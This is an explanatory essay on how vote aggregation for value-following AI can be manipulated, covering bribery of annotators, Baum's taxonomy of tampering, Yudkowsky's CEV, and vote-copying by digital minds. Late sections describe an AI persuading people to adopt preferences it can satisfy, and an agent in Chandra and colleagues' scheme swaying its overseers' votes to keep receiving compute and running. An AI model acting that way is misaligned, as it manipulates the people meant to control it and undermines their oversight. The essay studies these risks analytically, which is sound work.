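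A briber can also pay A's supporters not to vote, since outsiders can often see who voted. And if an organiser publishes complete rankings, a briber can use them to check how bribed people voted. With ten options, the briber could tell each voter to put B first and the other nine in a particular order, then look for that ranking among the published ballots. There are 362,880 possible orders, enough to give every bribed voter a different one.

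### Can annotators work in secret?

The secret ballot is poorly suited to annotation because a developer normally needs to know who produced which labels, to pay people and check their work. Several defences against other attacks also need this information. The pessimistic median needs a separate reward function for each annotator, Hao and Duan's method tracks each worker's errors, and a cap on each person's influence requires a record of what that person judged.

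The developer can keep these records without showing them to outsiders. But annotators who work at home can photograph or record their screens, or let the briber use their accounts. Supervised offices without phones would make proof harder to obtain, but they would cost more and fewer people could take part. The developer could also let annotators change their answers later without leaving a visible trace, so a screenshot would no longer prove which answer counted. A briber who controlled the account until the deadline could still get round this.

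None of these measures protects annotators from the developer. If a company tells its annotators which answers it wants and can see what each one submits, it can reward those who comply.

Secrecy also conflicts with outside checks. X publishes Community Notes ratings, which lets researchers test the algorithm but also lets a briber check whether a contributor rated a note as promised. If X kept the ratings secret, bribers would lose this way to check, but outsiders would have to trust the company's count.

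A developer could sometimes publish totals instead of individual labels. If the reward function's features are fixed, the labels affect it only through one total per feature, so anyone with the list of comparisons and those totals could repeat the fit without seeing any annotator's answers. With many comparisons per feature, a briber could learn little about a single label from the totals, although they might still recognise one with an unusually large effect. Outsiders could confirm that the reward function matched the totals, but not that the developer had added up the labels honestly.

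## What if someone changes the population or its values instead of the votes?

Strategyproof rules and secret ballots protect the votes that people cast, but an attacker can also change who is there to vote and what they want. In the 60–40 vote between policies A and B, B wins if 21 supporters of A die beforehand, or if 11 of them sincerely change their minds. In either case, every ballot is honest, nobody has taken a bribe, and an audit of the count would find nothing wrong.

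Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examined what this means for AI systems that would follow the combined values of society. Baum calls any action that changes those combined values to suit the actor a manipulation, which covers teaching ethics as well as genocide. The designers of such an AI must decide whose values count (standing), how the AI learns each person's values (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation). Someone can tamper with these decisions while designing the system, or leave the design alone and change the society that it reads:

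| Decision | Tampering with the design | Tampering in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | – |

The last cell is empty because Baum counts any change to how the system combines values, even one made by hacking, as a change to the design. Outsiders can also influence the design by deceiving or pressuring the designers.

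Designers can tamper without doing anything that looks improper, because each decision has several defensible answers. For instance, everyone's values could count equally, or strongly held values could count for more. A designer could work out which answer leads to the result they want and then defend it on principle.

### Killing everyone who disagrees

In Baum's main example, an actor wants an AI to follow one ethical view and kills everyone who holds a different one. The AI examines the survivors' values, finds that they agree, and follows their view. Election researchers would classify this as control by deleting voters.

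The attack works because the AI gives standing only to living people and reads their values after the killing. The AI followed its instructions correctly by excluding the dead. If it had recorded everyone's values before the killing and kept counting them, A would still have its 60 votes.

Baum also imagines a world of two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a very powerful AI that follows the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows only the attackers' values. The first country's generous decision to count everyone gave the second a reason to attack. The attacker might also miscalculate and destroy itself, since governments had considered nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter.

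Baum accepts that laws against murder and the scale of killing required make such attacks unlikely, except perhaps where an AI is extremely powerful. A country capable of this might find it easier to seize the other country's computers. But past killings can bias an AI even if nobody intended that effect. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if there had been no genocide. They also tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so an AI that counts only the living gives those values less weight. Nobody can say exactly how much less, partly because imported diseases would have killed many people anyway.

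### What extrapolation removes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that followed his extrapolated wishes would see that he wants box B. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would ask its programmers or shut down.

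In principle, extrapolation would prevent most attacks on measurement. The AI would model people's minds instead of asking them questions, so loaded questions and false ballots would have no effect, and a briber would have no ballots to buy. Propaganda would also be much less effective. If 11 supporters of A switched to B because of a false report that A is dangerous, their extrapolated selves would know the truth and switch back. Extrapolation could also remove hatred that people wish they did not feel. But the essay describes a goal and leaves out the technical details of building such an AI.

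Forced changes of character are harder to undo, because the extrapolation starts from each person as they are now. Someone whose captors taught them from birth to despise A may hold no false belief that new facts would correct, and may wish to become even more devoted. The attack fails only if enough knowledge and reflection would change such people's values, and nobody knows whether they would.

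Extrapolation does not protect against attacks on whose values count. Yudkowsky bases the process on humanity's billions "as they exist today", and his later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still refers to "currently existing humans". People who die before the process begins are therefore not counted.

An attacker may need a majority only once, because the extrapolated population could rewrite the procedure, including the rule about who counts. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. An attacker may not need a majority at all, because in the original proposal a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The attacker could try to raise a small group of zealots, although extrapolation might soften their zeal.

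### Voters who can be copied

In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story on the forum LessWrong, Dr. Evil learns that an AI is about to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes. He scans his brain into a computer and makes a trillion copies of it, which leaves everyone else with less than 1% of the total weight. He has storage for only a few hundred minds, but the copies are nearly identical, so they compress into little more space than one. He gives each copy a unique experience to make sure the AI counts them separately.

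This problem could become real if computers can run minds that deserve moral consideration. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over taxes and property. Unlike a fake account in a survey, each copy of such a mind might have as good a claim to a vote as any human.

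Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that constitutions would change to stop the richest candidate from creating the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making creators share their vote with their copies. Suppose one supporter of B in the 60–40 vote makes 21 copies. If each copy has a full vote, B wins 61–60. If the copies share one vote with the original, each of the 22 has 1/22 of a vote and B stays at 40. Sharing the vote requires a record of who copied whom but no measure of how similar the copies are, so Dr. Evil's unique experiences would not help him.

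Copies may develop different preferences, however. A copy who came to prefer A after 30 years would still have 1/22 of a vote, while a human born on the day of the copying would have a full vote. A company could also design new minds that are not copies of any voter. Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on reproduction, such as quotas or a deposit large enough to support each new mind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* objects that licensing would produce either a huge majority of copies without rights or an illegal population that the government must brutally suppress.

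Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to protect human interests. This uses Dr. Evil's method for defence, because the creators choose the voters' values before the voters exist. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people would object to engineering a child's values in this way. They reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. Baum points out that a single attack could change the values of many mass-produced minds, so the protective majority might vanish all at once.

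### An AI that changes the preferences it follows

The AI itself may gain by changing people's values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. One difficulty listed in *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, is that such a machine might try to control people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Baum cites Russell's brief remarks on "preference engineering" as a rare earlier discussion of changing people's values instead of taking them as fixed.

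Suppose 60 people want policy A and 40 want policy B. An AI scores one point for each person who gets the policy they want, and it can carry out B but not A. Carrying out B earns it 40 points, or 100 if it first persuades A's supporters to want B. A developer could remove this incentive by scoring the AI on people's original preferences, so that B earns 40 points however many people the AI persuades. But then the AI would also keep following the old preferences of people who changed their minds for good reasons.

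An AI could also score well by creating people who are easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom describe a digital mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. An AI that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible could make billions of such minds and never have to do anything for them.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme encountered this problem in *Resourced Authority* (2026) while designing a way for the public to control an AI agent already in use. People who want the agent to run, and people who want it to stop, contribute a special currency. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours many small contributors over one large one. For example, five supporters who give 4 units each produce support of 100, while one objector who gives 36 units produces support of 36. If supporters are far enough ahead, the agent receives computing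 power for the next period, up to a safety limit that contributions cannot raise.

The agent has no currency of its own, but it can influence the people who do. It can persuade them, create an appearance of popular support, or behave especially well to build a reputation. Suppose 60 objectors and 40 supporters give one unit each, which produces 3,600 against 1,600. The agent could win over 11 objectors. It could also leave everyone on the same side and make its supporters care more. If each of them gave slightly more than 2.25 units, their total would pass 3,600. (Both figures ignore the lead that the scheme requires.)

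Chandra and colleagues call the scheme robust if the decision stays the same whenever influence shifts people's values by no more than a chosen amount, δ. They leave open how to achieve this. A rule based only on people's current values cannot be robust for every possible population unless it always gives the same answer. If one population would approve the agent and another would reject it, the first can be changed into the second in steps smaller than δ. The decision must flip at some step, and an influence smaller than δ is enough to change it there. Protection is therefore possible only when the decision is not close, or when the rule uses evidence other than people's current values.

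Chandra and colleagues also use other evidence, but mostly after the decision. Their scheme assigns liability based on verified outcomes instead of popular feeling, and a vote to halt the agent leads to a pause and a review. But verified outcomes do not directly enter the calculation that releases computing power, so an agent that has won over the public could keep running within its safety limit. They acknowledge that their measures "constrain but do not solve" the problem, and they exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

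### Fixing the list of voters

One defence against these attacks is to fix the electorate at a certain date. If an organiser lists 100 people and records their values on that day, later deaths, births and copies don't affect the result, and the armed country in Baum's example can no longer gain votes by killing. If the AI extrapolates people's values, the records would need enough detail to reconstruct how each person thinks. The fixed list would also exclude everyone born later, and attackers who learned of the date in advance could act before it.

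Any date chosen for counting the population also favours some groups. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* considers using the population of the year 2000, but asks why groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000 should benefit. Another suggests counting every human who could exist, which would make copying oneself pointless. Someone replies that designers would then have to define a human mind, and could get any result they liked by choosing a suitable prototype. If they used the average of existing people as the prototype, Dr. Evil could shift that average by making copies of himself.

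Another proposal in the same discussion is to ignore only population changes that someone caused on purpose. An opponent answers that Rome wiped out the Carthaginians, but nobody proposes adding a few million of them to the count. The proposer replies that Rome was not trying to influence an AI, and that societies in effect forgive old crimes. The same reasoning would excuse the genocide in the Americas. Testing for intent would also miss accidents. For example, a scientist might make a trillion copies of himself to work on a problem and unintentionally outweigh the rest of humanity.

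Counting the victims of past wrongs requires knowing their values as well as their number. Suppose the 21 dead supporters of A belonged to a group of 30 who all preferred A. The remaining voters favour B by 40 to 39, and multiplying every vote by the same amount would not change that. The organiser could instead give the group's nine survivors the weight of all 30, restoring A's 60–40 win. But each of the nine would then have 3.3 votes, so a briber would need to pay only four of them, rather than the 11 people needed in the original vote. For older crimes, the organiser would also have to guess what the descendants the victims never had would have valued.

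### Who decides which influences are acceptable?

Designers could tell an AI to disregard values that people acquired through improper influence. They cannot exclude every influence, because people form their values through teaching and argument. Baum offers three possible grounds for calling a manipulation good or bad:

- The society's existing collective process supports or opposes it.
- It improves or worsens the decisions about standing, measurement or aggregation.
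- An ethical theory that does not depend on society's combined values approves or condemns it.

The campaign for women's suffrage was a good manipulation because it improved standing, meaning whose values are counted. Killing rivals is bad by the society's own process if that process has outlawed murder. It is neutral in terms of standing if only living adults count, because the dead no longer have values to leave out. In a dictatorship whose laws do not come from a collective process, the killing would be bad only according to an independent ethical theory.

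Baum concludes that the standard for judging manipulations cannot come from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are. If the AI asked the 79 survivors of the 60–40 vote whether the killings should affect the result, and they split as they did in the vote, they would say yes by 40 to 39. The original 100 would have said no by 60 to 40. Somebody has to decide which group to ask, and a vote on that question would raise the same problem.

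The argument is sound for the starting point, but the public can still decide a lot afterwards. Once designers choose an initial population, it can set rules for later changes, much as a constitution does. Designers could also look for rules that any plausible initial population would accept. People who disagree about A and B probably agree that nobody should kill them over their disagreement. They are less likely to agree about religious schooling or political advertising, where the choice of population could determine the rule.

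One objection is that designers who set the standard impose their own values on everyone else. Yudkowsky shared this worry and refused to write any rights into the AI, expecting to get at least three out of ten wrong. He preferred an off switch, such as a "Last Judge" who might look at the predicted outcome and only approve or reject it. The programmers could try about three starting procedures in all, because searching through many for one that suited them would be gerrymandering. If the first one failed, they should rethink their whole strategy before trying another.

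Among the 23 voters whose ballots gave different results under different rules, B won under plurality, C under Borda and A under instant runoff. A designer who could try just those three rules and reject unwelcome results could get any of the three options. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The designers' values therefore still enter the system if they leave out rights, and the 20% in his example then depend on the Last Judge.

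Baum suggests that designers could avoid some of these problems by giving the AI a goal that does not depend on what people value, such as maximising happiness. Killing people for their opinions would no longer change the goal, but someone could change the result by altering how much happiness different beings can feel. A hybrid system would mainly maximise happiness and follow society's values where doing so reduced happiness only slightly. This would limit the harm from a rigged vote, but if A and B produced about equal happiness, killing 21 supporters of A would still make the AI choose B.
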